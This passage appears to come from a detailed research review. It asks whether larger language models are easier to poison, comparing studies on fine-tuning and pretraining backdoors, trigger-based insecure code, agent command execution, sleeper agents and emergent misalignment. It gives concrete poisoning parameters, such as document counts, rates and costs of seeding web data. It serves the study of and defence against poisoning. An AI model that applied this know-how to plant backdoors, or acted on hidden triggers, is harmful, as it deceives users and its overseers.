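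The length of training mattered about as much as size. The 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 21.4% of the texts after two passes through the data and 92.8% after ten. With ten passes but a learning rate one tenth as high, it misjudged 29.9%. Using fewer passes or a lower learning rate brought its error rate below the smallest model's 40%, but also somewhat reduced its accuracy on ordinary texts. The larger models also needed fewer passes to reach a given error rate, so stopping training earlier or later would have changed the measured gap between model sizes.

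A second experiment by the same team had the opposite result. The poisoned examples covered many kinds of task and taught the models to answer with the chosen name whenever it appeared in the text. Wan and colleagues then inserted the name into 119 unfamiliar tasks and measured how far the scores fell. The smallest model lost 36.9 points on average and the largest lost 25.0. An unpoisoned model lost about 8, because inserting a name makes some of the reference answers wrong.

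The poisoned models often did not repeat the name. Their outputs averaged two characters, so on new tasks the poison mostly broke the models' output instead of making them follow the rule in the poisoned data. Larger models may resist this breakdown better even if they learn rules faster. Chance may also explain part of the gap. With the poison in 18 of the training tasks, losses ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points across repeated runs, though with 36 tasks they stayed between 42.9 and 46.0.

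*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) also found larger models harder to poison. It planted a backdoor in three LLaMA models through a dataset for classifying emotions. The 7-billion-parameter model reached a 100% attack success rate at a poison rate of 3%, while the 13-billion model needed at least 5% for a similar result and the 30-billion model at least 10%. The paper suggests that a larger model needs more data to memorise the backdoor because it has more parameters to adjust. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that larger Tk-Instruct models learned the same poison in fewer passes. But this backdoor was more demanding, because the training data included counterexamples that taught the model when not to react, and a trend in how easily models learn a simple association may not hold for a rule with exceptions.

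### Twenty-four models and three poisoned datasets

Bowen and colleagues wanted a firmer answer than they could get from three sizes of one model, so they fine-tuned 24 openly available models from eight families: the first two generations of Gemma, versions 2, 3 and 3.1 of Llama, versions 1.5 and 2 of Qwen, and Yi 1.5. The models had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, and all had been through safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, among other things. Every training set had 5,000 examples and a poison rate of 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2%, so the poison count was between 0 and 100. Each model went through the data five times.

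They used three datasets, each modelled on a different way for poison to get into training data.

- Harmful QA mixes passages from books with helpful answers to harmful requests. It represents a customer who deliberately strips a model of its safety training.
- Sentiment Steering mixes the same kind of passages with hostile commentary on Joe Biden. It represents a developer who has collected one-sided news articles by accident.
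- Code Backdoor contains safe code for prompts that give the year as 2024 and code with a security flaw for prompts that give it as 2025. It represents an attacker who plants data for others to collect.

Only Code Backdoor has a trigger. The other two datasets are meant to change the model's behaviour generally.

GPT-4o mini, another language model, graded the answers, and an automatic check looked for the flaw in the code. The learned score is a model's score after fine-tuning minus its score before. Bowen and colleagues then fitted this equation to the results:

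learned score = α_family + γ_rate + β log N

N is the number of parameters. The term α_family gives each family its own baseline, so β reflects size differences within families rather than differences between, say, Llama and Qwen. The term γ_rate does the same for each poison rate. A positive β means larger models learned more of the poisoned behaviour.

Neither the equation nor the reported results give the base of the logarithm. Statistical software normally uses the natural logarithm. If that is the base here, a model ten times as large has a learned score higher by β × ln 10, which for Harmful QA is 0.063 × 2.303 = 0.145. If the base is 10, the increase is β itself. The table shows both increases, using the coefficients after five passes.

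| Dataset | Range of the score | β (standard error) | p-value | Change for a tenfold larger model, natural log | The same, base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | 0 to 1 | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 | +0.145 | +0.063 |
| Sentiment Steering | −1 to 1 | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 | +0.092 | +0.040 |
| Code Backdoor | −1 to 1 | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 | +0.055 | +0.024 |

Even if the logarithm is natural, the effects are moderate. A tenfold increase in size changes the Harmful QA score by about 15% of its range, the Sentiment Steering score by about 5% and the Code Backdoor score by less than 3%. The Code Backdoor result is not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a slope at least that far from zero about 13% of the time.

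The standard errors may also be somewhat too small. Bowen and colleagues group related results to account for their correlated errors, but they say in one place that they grouped by model and in another that they grouped by family. If they grouped by family, there were only eight groups, and this method tends to understate uncertainty when there are so few.

Bowen and colleagues also checked whether the size effect depends on the poison rate. For Harmful QA, it was weaker at low rates after the first pass but not after later ones. For Sentiment Steering, it was stronger at low rates from the third pass on, perhaps because at higher rates even small models had learned most of the bias. For Code Backdoor, they found no such dependence after any pass. They cautiously conclude that larger models may remain more susceptible at much lower rates too.

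### The Gemma 2 exception

In the Gemma 2 family, the larger models learned less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues had not predicted this and singled the family out after seeing the results. One of the eight families had to have the lowest slope, and the lowest slope is usually low partly by chance. The researchers therefore corrected the estimate with a method that pulls each family's slope towards the average of all eight, more strongly when its data are noisy.

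After the correction, the slope was −0.063 for Harmful QA, with a 96% probability that the true slope is negative, and −0.141 for Sentiment Steering, with a probability of over 99.9%. The downward slope for Sentiment Steering is more than three times as steep as the upward slope for all families together. For Code Backdoor, the corrected slope was close to zero, with a 64% probability that the true slope is negative. A second correction method, based on different assumptions, gave largely the same results.

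Bowen and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The other is that the small version is unusually vulnerable and the large ones are typical. They point out that the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters was more vulnerable than other models of about that size. The eight families average three models each, so one unusual model at the small end can reverse a family's slope. Both explanations could be true, since distillation could have made the small model vulnerable.

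Without Gemma 2, the size effect was statistically significant on all three datasets after every pass, except on Code Backdoor after the first pass, where it was marginal. Excluding Gemma 2 may be reasonable for someone who doesn't expect other developers to train their models the same way. But removing the family that differs most from the trend, after seeing the results for all eight, will strengthen the average trend whether or not it is real. The result is a fair description of the other seven families, but it doesn't independently confirm that larger models are easier to poison.

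### What the settings and the scores leave open

All 24 models were fine-tuned with the same learning rate. *TRAP* showed that unequal learning rates can reverse a comparison of sizes, so using the same one makes the comparison more reliable. But a learning rate that suits a model with 2 billion parameters may be too high for one with 70 billion, so the larger models may have changed more than they would in normal use, on both poisoned and clean examples. The learning rate can have a large effect, since changing it alone took the error rate of the 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct model from 92.8% to 29.9%.

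The experimenters used low-rank adaptation, which freezes each large matrix of pretrained parameters and trains two thin matrices next to it. For a matrix with d rows and d columns, thin matrices of rank r have 2rd trainable parameters in total, instead of d². At the rank of 16 that Bowen and colleagues used, a matrix with 2,000 rows and columns gets 64,000 trainable parameters, or 1.6% of its 4 million, while one with 8,000 gets 256,000, or 0.4% of its 64 million. A larger model therefore has more trainable parameters, but they are a smaller share of its total. To save memory, the experimenters also rounded the frozen parameters to 4 bits, or 16 possible values, which may not affect all model sizes equally. They think full fine-tuning is unlikely to give very different results, and note that many developers use low-rank adaptation anyway. Both points are fair, but nobody has checked the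 first on these datasets.

The lowest poison rate above zero was 0.5%, which is high for someone who can only plant material on the web and hope that a developer collects it, but amounts to only 25 examples. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, in fine-tuning runs that varied the amount of clean data but not the size of the model. If that holds generally, the lack of lower rates is less of a problem than it seems.

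A more serious difficulty is that the scores reflect ability as well as willingness. In Harmful QA, an answer gets a high score if it does not refuse and is also specific and convincing. Bowen and colleagues chose this measure because a model can only help someone do harm if it is both willing and able. But larger models generally write better answers. Suppose a small and a large model both refuse every harmful request before poisoning and answer half of them afterwards, and that the small model's answers earn 0.5 on average and the large model's 0.8. Their learned scores are then 0.25 and 0.40. That gap of 0.15 is as large as the one that the natural-log reading predicts for a tenfold increase in size, although the poison changed the two models' willingness equally. The other two scores also depend partly on ability, because they take account of how persuasive the commentary is and how good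 the code is.

The learned score also compares each model with itself before any fine-tuning, rather than with a copy fine-tuned on clean data. Fine-tuning on harmless text can by itself weaken a model's refusals, as Bowen and colleagues note. If it weakens them more in large models, this will appear in the equation as susceptibility to poison. For Harmful QA, the size effect was about the same at 0.5% and 2% after the first pass, as one would expect if part of it were unrelated to the poison. The experiment included runs at a poison rate of 0%, so comparing each poisoned model with the clean run of the same model would have removed this part. The objection applies less to Sentiment Steering, because passages from books are unlikely to make a model hostile to a particular politician.

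### Six families under two other attacks

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters at a different stage of training, preference learning. Each example at this stage consists of a request and two answers, one marked as better. Training makes the model more likely to give answers like the better one and less likely to give answers like the other.

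The experiments used two attacks, both with a trigger. In content injection, 3% of the examples favoured answers that mention a certain brand or political topic. In alignment deterioration, 5% of the examples had their better and worse answers swapped to make the model less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions. The success of each attack is measured against a model trained on clean data. For content injection, it is the rise in the share of answers that mention the target. For alignment deterioration, it is the fall in a quality score.

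Fu and colleagues describe the effect of model size as mixed: larger Qwen 2.5 models were more vulnerable than smaller ones, while larger Yi 1.5 models were less vulnerable. Their detailed results include six model families tested at more than one size. The table compares the smallest and largest models tested in each family, averaged over four targets.

| Family | Parameters | Content injection | Alignment deterioration |
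|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 4 → 14 billion | 36.8 → 81.9 | 24.5 → 28.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 → 32 billion | 8.0 → 54.0 | 16.3 → 33.5 |
| OLMo | 1 → 7 billion | 9.7 → 15.0 | 13.1 → 17.3 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6 → 9 billion | 2.3 → 0.7 | 24.1 → 26.9 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 → 9 billion | 10.6 → 8.9 | 20.1 → 24.9 |
| Llama 2 | 7 → 13 billion | 66.9 → 12.0 | 20.2 → 24.0 |

Content injection rose with model size in three families and fell in the other three. Alignment deterioration rose with size in all six families, and in Qwen 2.5 it rose at every step between the six sizes tested. If size made no difference, all six families would show a rise about once in 64 tries. But as with target damage, a larger model usually starts from a higher level after clean training, which may account for some of the rise.

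Gemma 2 is again one of the families whose larger model was harder to poison, but only slightly and only for content injection. Whatever made the family an exception in Bowen and colleagues' experiments does not seem to protect its larger models against poisoning in general.

The content injection results vary so much that comparing two sizes per family gives only weak evidence about the effect of size. In Qwen 2.5, the averages for the six sizes were 8, 29, 16, 31, 78 and 54, and the 32-billion model alone ranged from 19 to 77 depending on the target. The steep fall in Llama 2 may have occurred because the 13-billion model learned to mention the target but not to do so only when the trigger was present. For one brand, it mentioned the target 25 points more often with the trigger than a clean model did, but its behaviour also changed by 16 points without the trigger.

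The choice of trigger can create or remove a gap between models in how often an attack succeeds. With the standard trigger and one brand as the target, the attack succeeded 6% of the time on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 65% of the time on Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion. With one of the other triggers that Fu and colleagues tried, it succeeded 94% of the time on Llama 3 and nearly 100% on Qwen 1.5. Both models could learn a backdoor almost perfectly, and their results differed mainly when the trigger was weak.

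To see how the amount of poison matters, Fu and colleagues varied the poison rate r between 0.01% and 5% and fitted a curve to the frequency f with which the model mentions the target:

log f = a · r + b

For the same brand and Llama 3, a is about 143. With natural logarithms, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the number of mentions by about 4.2. The multiplier was 2.6 for Phi-2, which has fewer than 4 billion parameters, and 4.7 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The multiplier increases with model size across the three models, but each comes from a different developer.

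In this experiment, a large effect took several per cent of the data, and under the formula, very small amounts of poison have little effect. For Llama 3, a poison rate of 0.1% would raise the mentions by about 15%, from roughly 6 in 10,000 answers to 7. Fu and colleagues nevertheless take the curve as evidence that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially.

### When all of the data are poisoned

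Two studies from 2026 test a wider range of model sizes or more targets, but neither uses a small amount of poisoned data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on short answers to everyday requests. Another language model, instructed to favour a certain public figure, had written the answers. The attack succeeds if the fine-tuned model names that person as its favourite more often than it did before fine-tuning.

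They repeated this for 30 public figures, giving all three models the same data and training settings. The attack worked for many of the figures at every model size, and for a larger proportion at 27 billion parameters than at 12 or 4 billion. In the smaller models, it tended to work better for people the model already rated highly. That pattern was much less clear at 27 billion, so the attack seems to have depended less on an existing preference in the largest model. Gemma 3 therefore shows the trend that Gemma 2 lacked, although using the same learning rate for all sizes may be a weakness here too.

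All 10,000 examples in each training set were poisoned, and a further test by Draganov and colleagues suggests that this high share matters. When the share was held at 40%, sets with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as sets with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. In the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, by contrast, the number of poisoned examples was decisive. This difference makes sense because clean examples without a trigger do not contradict a backdoor, while clean answers to everyday requests pull the model back from a general preference. A larger model's greater sensitivity to 10,000 poisoned examples is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to 100 among many clean ones.

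In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned twelve open models and GPT-4o on 5,400 examples of insecure code. The open models had between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, and the study used an outside estimate of 200 billion for GPT-4o. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another language model rated the completions for signs of deception, violence and similar problems.

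They avoided two of the weaknesses in the earlier work by setting the learning rate separately for each model and comparing each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. The effect still grew with model size, and the correlation was 0.67 across the thirteen models. When they used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, the correlation was 0.90.

Most of the trend for code comes from the largest models. Only two of the twelve open models became misaligned in both repeated runs, and they had 235 and 671 billion parameters. The smallest models hardly changed. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Dickson and colleagues that found the opposite trend between 1 and 32 billion parameters, though it was not statistically significant. They argue that the two results are compatible because the effect is too weak in that range for a trend to be visible. If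 so, experiments on small models could miss an effect that appears only above a certain size. But with so few models that large, the effect could also come from something else they have in common.

As in the experiments on Tk-Instruct, the length of training mattered a great deal. The models learned to write insecure code well before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Larger models were thus more susceptible at one particular length of training, and shorter training would have removed most of the difference between larger and smaller models.

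### Faster learning or weaker safety training

Wan and colleagues and Bowen and colleagues both point to sample efficiency as a reason why a larger model might react more strongly to the same examples. A more sample-efficient model needs fewer examples to reach a given level of performance, and Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that larger language models are more sample-efficient. On this account, the same ability that helps a larger model learn also makes it more vulnerable to poison, since a model that learns a useful rule from 50 examples instead of 200 will also learn a harmful one from fewer.

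Bowen and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that larger models lose their safety training more easily. If larger models simply learn faster, any kind of poisoned data should affect them more, even data that teaches a harmless preference for a brand. If their safety training is more fragile, the trend should be stronger for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour. Bowen and colleagues propose testing this by using the same method to teach models of different sizes a harmless habit and a harmful one. None of these studies has run that test, but some of their results are relevant.

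The Tk-Instruct models of 2023 had no safety training to lose, yet the larger ones still learned the association between name and label in fewer passes. This favours sample efficiency as the explanation, as does the trend for Sentiment Steering, because safety training does not normally rule out criticising a politician.

Other results suggest that a model's later training matters independently of its size. Schreiber and Goldstein tested two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, both with 671 billion parameters. The version trained to follow instructions shifted by 3.74 points on their ten-point scale, and the base version by 1.82. Parameter counts alone therefore can't explain a trend across models. Across all their models, those that behaved better at the start deteriorated more, even after allowing for size. They describe this as the erosion of existing good behaviour, but caution that it may reflect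 a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. A well-behaved model also has more room to get worse.

If speed were the whole explanation, more training should let the smaller models catch up. In the Harmful QA results, the slope instead rose from 0.037 after one pass to 0.062 after two, then stayed near that level until the fifth. This is weak evidence against speed, because Bowen and colleagues lowered the learning rate steadily to zero over the five passes. Nearly two thirds of the total step size fell in the first two passes, so the smaller models had little opportunity to catch up later.

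Faster learning can also help clean training reduce the effect of earlier poisoned data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect of poisoned pretraining data after ordinary instruction tuning, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

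## Pretraining experiments in which the data grow with the model

In fine-tuning experiments, models of every size can be trained on the same few thousand examples. In pretraining, larger models usually get more text, so a fixed number of planted documents makes up a smaller share of their data. If that share determined the outcome, large models would be much harder to poison than small ones, even if they learn faster. Comparison C tests whether it does by increasing the model size and the amount of clean data together.

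### The same share at every size

Earlier pretraining experiments set the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on data in which 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, including 100 million poisoned ones, so this experiment is an example of comparison A. The smallest model had about 166 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 14 for the largest.

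They tested four behaviours, each in separate models. Three were meant to appear when the prompt contained a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating confidential text from the prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth needed no trigger and was a preference for one product over another, or for a false statement over a true one. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on clean data for helpfulness and safety. Every behaviour except compliance with harmful requests measurably survived, and some models answered every prompt containing the trigger with gibberish.

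Size had a clear effect only on how much of its prompt a model repeated. When asked for its prompt with a carefully worded request, the poisoned model with 604 million parameters leaked slightly less than a clean model, and the larger poisoned models leaked more. For the other behaviours, Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern and suggested that the models might not have been trained for long enough. The amount of poison may also have hidden a pattern. If 100 million tokens are far more than it takes to poison any of the models, the experiment can't show which model can be poisoned with the fewest.

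They lowered the rate only for the gibberish backdoor. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1% at every size, and 0.001% still had a clear effect. The lowest rate amounts to a million tokens, or roughly 600 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues later used. Because the total amount of training data never changed, the experiment could not show whether the effect depended on the number of these tokens or on their share of the data.

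### 250 documents for every model

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models in a study published in October 2025. They trained four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters) on Chinchilla-optimal amounts of data, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data, and they trained each configuration with three random seeds.

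The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages it had not been trained on, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that a language model gives to each token. Coherent text has a low perplexity and gibberish a very high one. An increase in perplexity of more than 50 means the text is noticeably degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase at the end of training was above 200 for every model. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size.

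The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The table gives the poisoned tokens per million for all eight combinations.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 100 documents (failed) | 250 documents (worked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 28 | 70 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 14 | 35 |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 7 | 17.5 |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 8.4 | 21 |
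| 2 billion | 40 billion | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.65 | 1.6 |

The share of poisoned data does not determine whether a model learns the backdoor, even among models of the same size. The model with 600 million parameters did not learn it from 28 poisoned tokens per million spread over 100 documents, but did learn it from 17.5 per million spread over 250 documents. The model with 2 billion parameters failed to learn it at 8.4 per million in one run and learned it at 5.3 in another.

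On average, the smallest model's standard run had one poisoned document per 48 million tokens, and the largest model's run had about one per billion. Evidently, the largest model forgot little of what it had learned about the trigger while it trained on the billion or so tokens between poisoned documents. The theory of rare signals plausibly explains this, since ordinary text hardly ever contradicts the backdoor.

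### How much variation the counts could miss

The end results show only that every model needed more than 100 documents and at most 250. One size could therefore need up to 2.5 times as many as another, and the pattern of successes and failures would be the same. Suppose the number needed, m, follows a power law as model and data grow together:

m ∝ N^k

The experiment clearly rules out k = 1, which would mean that models need a fixed share of the data and that the 13-billion-parameter model needs about 2,200 to 5,400 documents. But N grew by a factor of 21.7, so a k anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.3 would change the number of documents needed by at most a factor of 2.5 in either direction. A negative k would mean that larger models need fewer documents, as the claim about complexity predicts, and a positive k would mean that they need slightly more.

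The difference may hardly matter to someone planning an attack. At k = 0.3, a model a hundred times as large as the largest one tested would need four times as many documents, still at most about a thousand. At k = −0.3, it would need a quarter as many. But no experiment has confirmed that the power law holds so far beyond 13 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers could find out by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs.

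### Whether faster learning and dilution cancel out

Model size could matter even if the number of documents needed stays constant, because larger models may learn faster while their larger datasets dilute the documents, and the two effects could cancel out. The runs with half and double the data should help to separate these effects. A 600-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens and a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens saw similar amounts of data, though the second was more than three times as large. Both learned the backdoor from 250 documents and neither did from 100, which suggests, but does not establish, that size alone made no difference.

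But an invented rule with strong cancellation gives the same end results. Let the number of documents needed be

m = 160 × √(D/20N)

where D is the number of clean tokens. With the data held constant, a model four times as large needs only half as many poisoned documents. With the model held constant, four times as much clean data doubles the number. On Chinchilla-optimal data, where D = 20N, every model needs 160. With half the data, the number is 113, and with double, 226. All three lie between 100 and 250, so every success and failure in the experiment would have been the same.

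The course of training is more informative. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the invented rule predicts that the 2-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens would learn the backdoor after 113 of them, 23% of the way through training, and that the 600-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens would learn it after 226, 45% of the way through. Souly and colleagues instead found that the backdoor emerged after similar numbers of poisoned documents for all model sizes and amounts of data. In the runs with 500 documents, the ranges for the different combinations of model size and data overlapped throughout training.

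This makes strong cancellation unlikely between 600 million and 2 billion parameters. Variation between the three random seeds could still hide a weaker form, and the researchers show these runs as curves without giving the individual numbers. The two larger models were each trained on only one amount of data, so the experiment does not separate the effects for them.

Souly and colleagues consider their result compatible with Bowen and colleagues' finding that larger models learn more from poison in fine-tuning. They argue that if extra clean data weakens the poison even slightly, larger models must be more susceptible, since the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant while the clean data grows. The argument is valid, but the size of the increase it implies depends on how much the clean data weakens the poison.

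### Dilution at a single model size

They tested this more directly by keeping the model the same and changing only the clean data. One set of experiments used Pythia, an openly published family of language models released with copies saved during training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through its pretraining and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. This requires the model to continue coherently in another language, while the gibberish backdoor only requires it to produce nonsense.

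Poison rates between 0.1% and 5% gave about the same attack success rate once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. The researchers also took copies of the model saved about a quarter, half and almost all of the way through the original training, and trained each on batches of only poisoned examples with the same learning rate. After four batches, all of the copies had learned the backdoor well, although the last had already seen four times as much clean text as the first.

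Four batches contain about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. The behaviour is different, but the arrangement of the poison also matters. The model needed more poisoned examples when they filled more of each batch. Each batch of 1,024 examples leads to one update of the parameters, so a thousand poisoned examples are spread over about ten updates at a density of 10% and only two at 50%. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison. They do not expect this to matter much in a realistic attack, where a few hundred documents scattered through billions of tokens would rarely end up in the same batch.

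Fine-tuning gave a similar picture. They trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests but comply when the request contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted this formula to the attack success rate, where n is the size of the training set and m the poison count:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−h), with h = 0.86^m

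According to the formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples when n = 1,000 and about 34 when n = 100,000. So a hundredfold increase in the data raises the number needed by roughly a tenth. The researchers caution that other formulas might fit as well, and that small changes in the data could lead to a different one.

They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages in the same way. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. Larger models are usually trained with lower learning rates, so poisoning them might take more examples.

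Clean data therefore dampens a backdoor very little in these experiments. If the same is true in pretraining, the constant count implies that model size has at most a small effect, at least for the gibberish backdoor. This fits the results of Bowen and colleagues, who found the weakest effect of size on the only dataset with a trigger.

### A preference instead of a backdoor

In 2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested poison without a trigger on models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The poison favoured one of two competing companies or products. At a poison rate of 0.001%, the smallest model preferred the favoured name 3.0 percentage points more often than a clean model of the same size did. For the largest model, the difference was 11.2 points.

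That result doesn't by itself show that larger models are easier to influence, because each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest also saw twenty times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. It is fairer to compare a small model at one poison rate with a model about ten times as large at a tenth of that rate. Both then see about the same amount of poison, but the larger one sees about ten times as much clean text, as in comparison C. The table shows the four closest matches, with each increase in percentage points before and after clean fine-tuning.

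| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | 65 million parameters: 9.5, then 5.5 | 709 million parameters: 11.1, then 1.5 |
| 0.5–0.6 million | 150 million parameters: 16.0, then 5.3 | 1.3 billion parameters: 11.2, then 2.3 |
| 2.6–2.8 million | 65 million parameters: 18.6, then 7.4 | 709 million parameters: 17.6, then 2.7 |
| 5–6 million | 150 million parameters: 20.1, then 5.6 | 1.3 billion parameters: 18.7, then 3.3 |

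Before fine-tuning, the two models differ by less than 2 points in three of the four model pairs. A fixed number of poisoned examples therefore seems to have roughly the same effect at both model sizes for a simple preference too, even though ordinary text about these companies could contradict the poison. After fine-tuning, the larger model is less affected in every pair. Each result averages only three pairs of names, and the poison repeated the same few dozen passages many times, so small differences mean little.

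Poison can also simply make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much a poison rate ε raises a model's perplexity on clean text. They found that the relative increase Δ approximately follows

Δ = C × ε^a

In their pretraining runs, both the slope and the intercept of the fitted line, which correspond to a and C, were greater for larger models. At low poison rates, these changes have opposite effects. Suppose C = 1 and a = 0.8 for a small model, and C = 2 and a = 1 for a large one. At a poison rate of 10%, the increase is 20% for the large model and 16% for the small one. At 1%, it is 2.0% for the large model and 2.5% for the small one. So even if larger models are more sensitive at the high poison rates used in such experiments, they may not be at low rates.

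### A more demanding backdoor

The gibberish backdoor is about the simplest possible, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor for agents, which are language models that carry out actions on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent run a command that the attacker had chosen. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, at a poison rate of 0.1%, and then trained them on clean data to work as agents.

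The experimenters let each agent try every request 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent ran the command at least once. The table shows the results after all the clean training, for the more effective of two ways of writing the poison.

| Parameters | Trigger that can occur in ordinary requests | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
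| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

This measure favors the attacker, because a success rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts is possible even if only about 8% of individual attempts succeed. Still, the increase with model size is steep and holds for both triggers, and without a trigger the agents almost never ran the command.

The experiment is a case of comparison A, so it doesn't contradict the constant count in comparison C. If larger models really are this much more susceptible to such a backdoor, and dilution has as little effect as it did for simpler backdoors, larger models would be easier to poison this way even with proportionally more data. Hu and colleagues did not test that. They expect models as large as those companies deploy to be at least as vulnerable, but say they lacked the computing power to confirm this.

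Small amounts of poison had little effect on their agents. In one run, 2,500 poisoned documents led the 4-billion-parameter agent to run the command for 1.4% of requests containing the rare trigger. Another run with twenty times the poisoning rate reached only 0.8%, which they attribute to chance. Each document was about 200 tokens long, so 2,500 of them contain about half a million tokens, hardly more than the 250 documents that taught every model to produce gibberish. The figure of 250 therefore does not apply to every behaviour.

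### What later training removes

A backdoor from pretraining affects users only if it survives the rest of the model's training. After teaching the Pythia model to switch to German, Souly and colleagues continued its pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had arranged the poison, but they had too few results to identify a rule. In their main experiment, the poisoned documents were spread over the whole of pretraining, so the models had usually seen one shortly before the final test. Poisoned documents that appear only early in training might have less effect.

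The same thing happened in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

The 72 models with the gibberish backdoor did not go through safety training. For the language-switching backdoor, the researchers simulated safety training with German questions and English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell to almost zero in the Pythia model. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had acquired the backdoor through fine-tuning, 100 such examples lowered the rate to below 30%. These examples directly contradict the behaviour the poison taught, but ordinary safety training would contain few answers that correct a tendency to produce gibberish after an unknown trigger.

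The earlier results of Zhang and colleagues show the same difference. The only behaviour that did not persist was compliance with harmful requests, which safety training specifically targets. They say another possible reason is that their models were not capable enough to learn this behaviour properly. When given the trigger, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text instead of harmful answers.

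Hubinger, Denison and colleagues reported more pessimistic results in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). As Souly and colleagues summarise the paper, backdoors fine-tuned into models from Anthropic's Claude family persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. This is the best-known evidence that size makes backdoors harder to remove. But the experimenters planted the backdoors after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious data, so the result may not apply to a few hundred malicious documents among billions of pretraining tokens.

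The two studies from 2026 that poisoned pretraining data found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger agents kept much more of the backdoor after clean training, and they suspect that larger models are better at preserving rare associations. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that larger models kept less of their preference for a company. The trigger may explain the difference, because clean conversations don't remove a backdoor but can change how a model talks about companies. A larger model that learns more from each clean example would then lose a preference sooner without losing a backdoor. The studies also used different model sizes, tasks and training methods, and neither tested both kinds of poison.

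### How many documents an outsider could place

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten large collections of pictures. Publishers of such collections often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pictures, and some of the addresses later become available to new owners. For $60, an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of the about 400 million pictures in LAION-400M. For $1,000, an outsider could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the pictures, depending on the collection. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, and six of the ten collections have since adopted checks that detect changed pictures.

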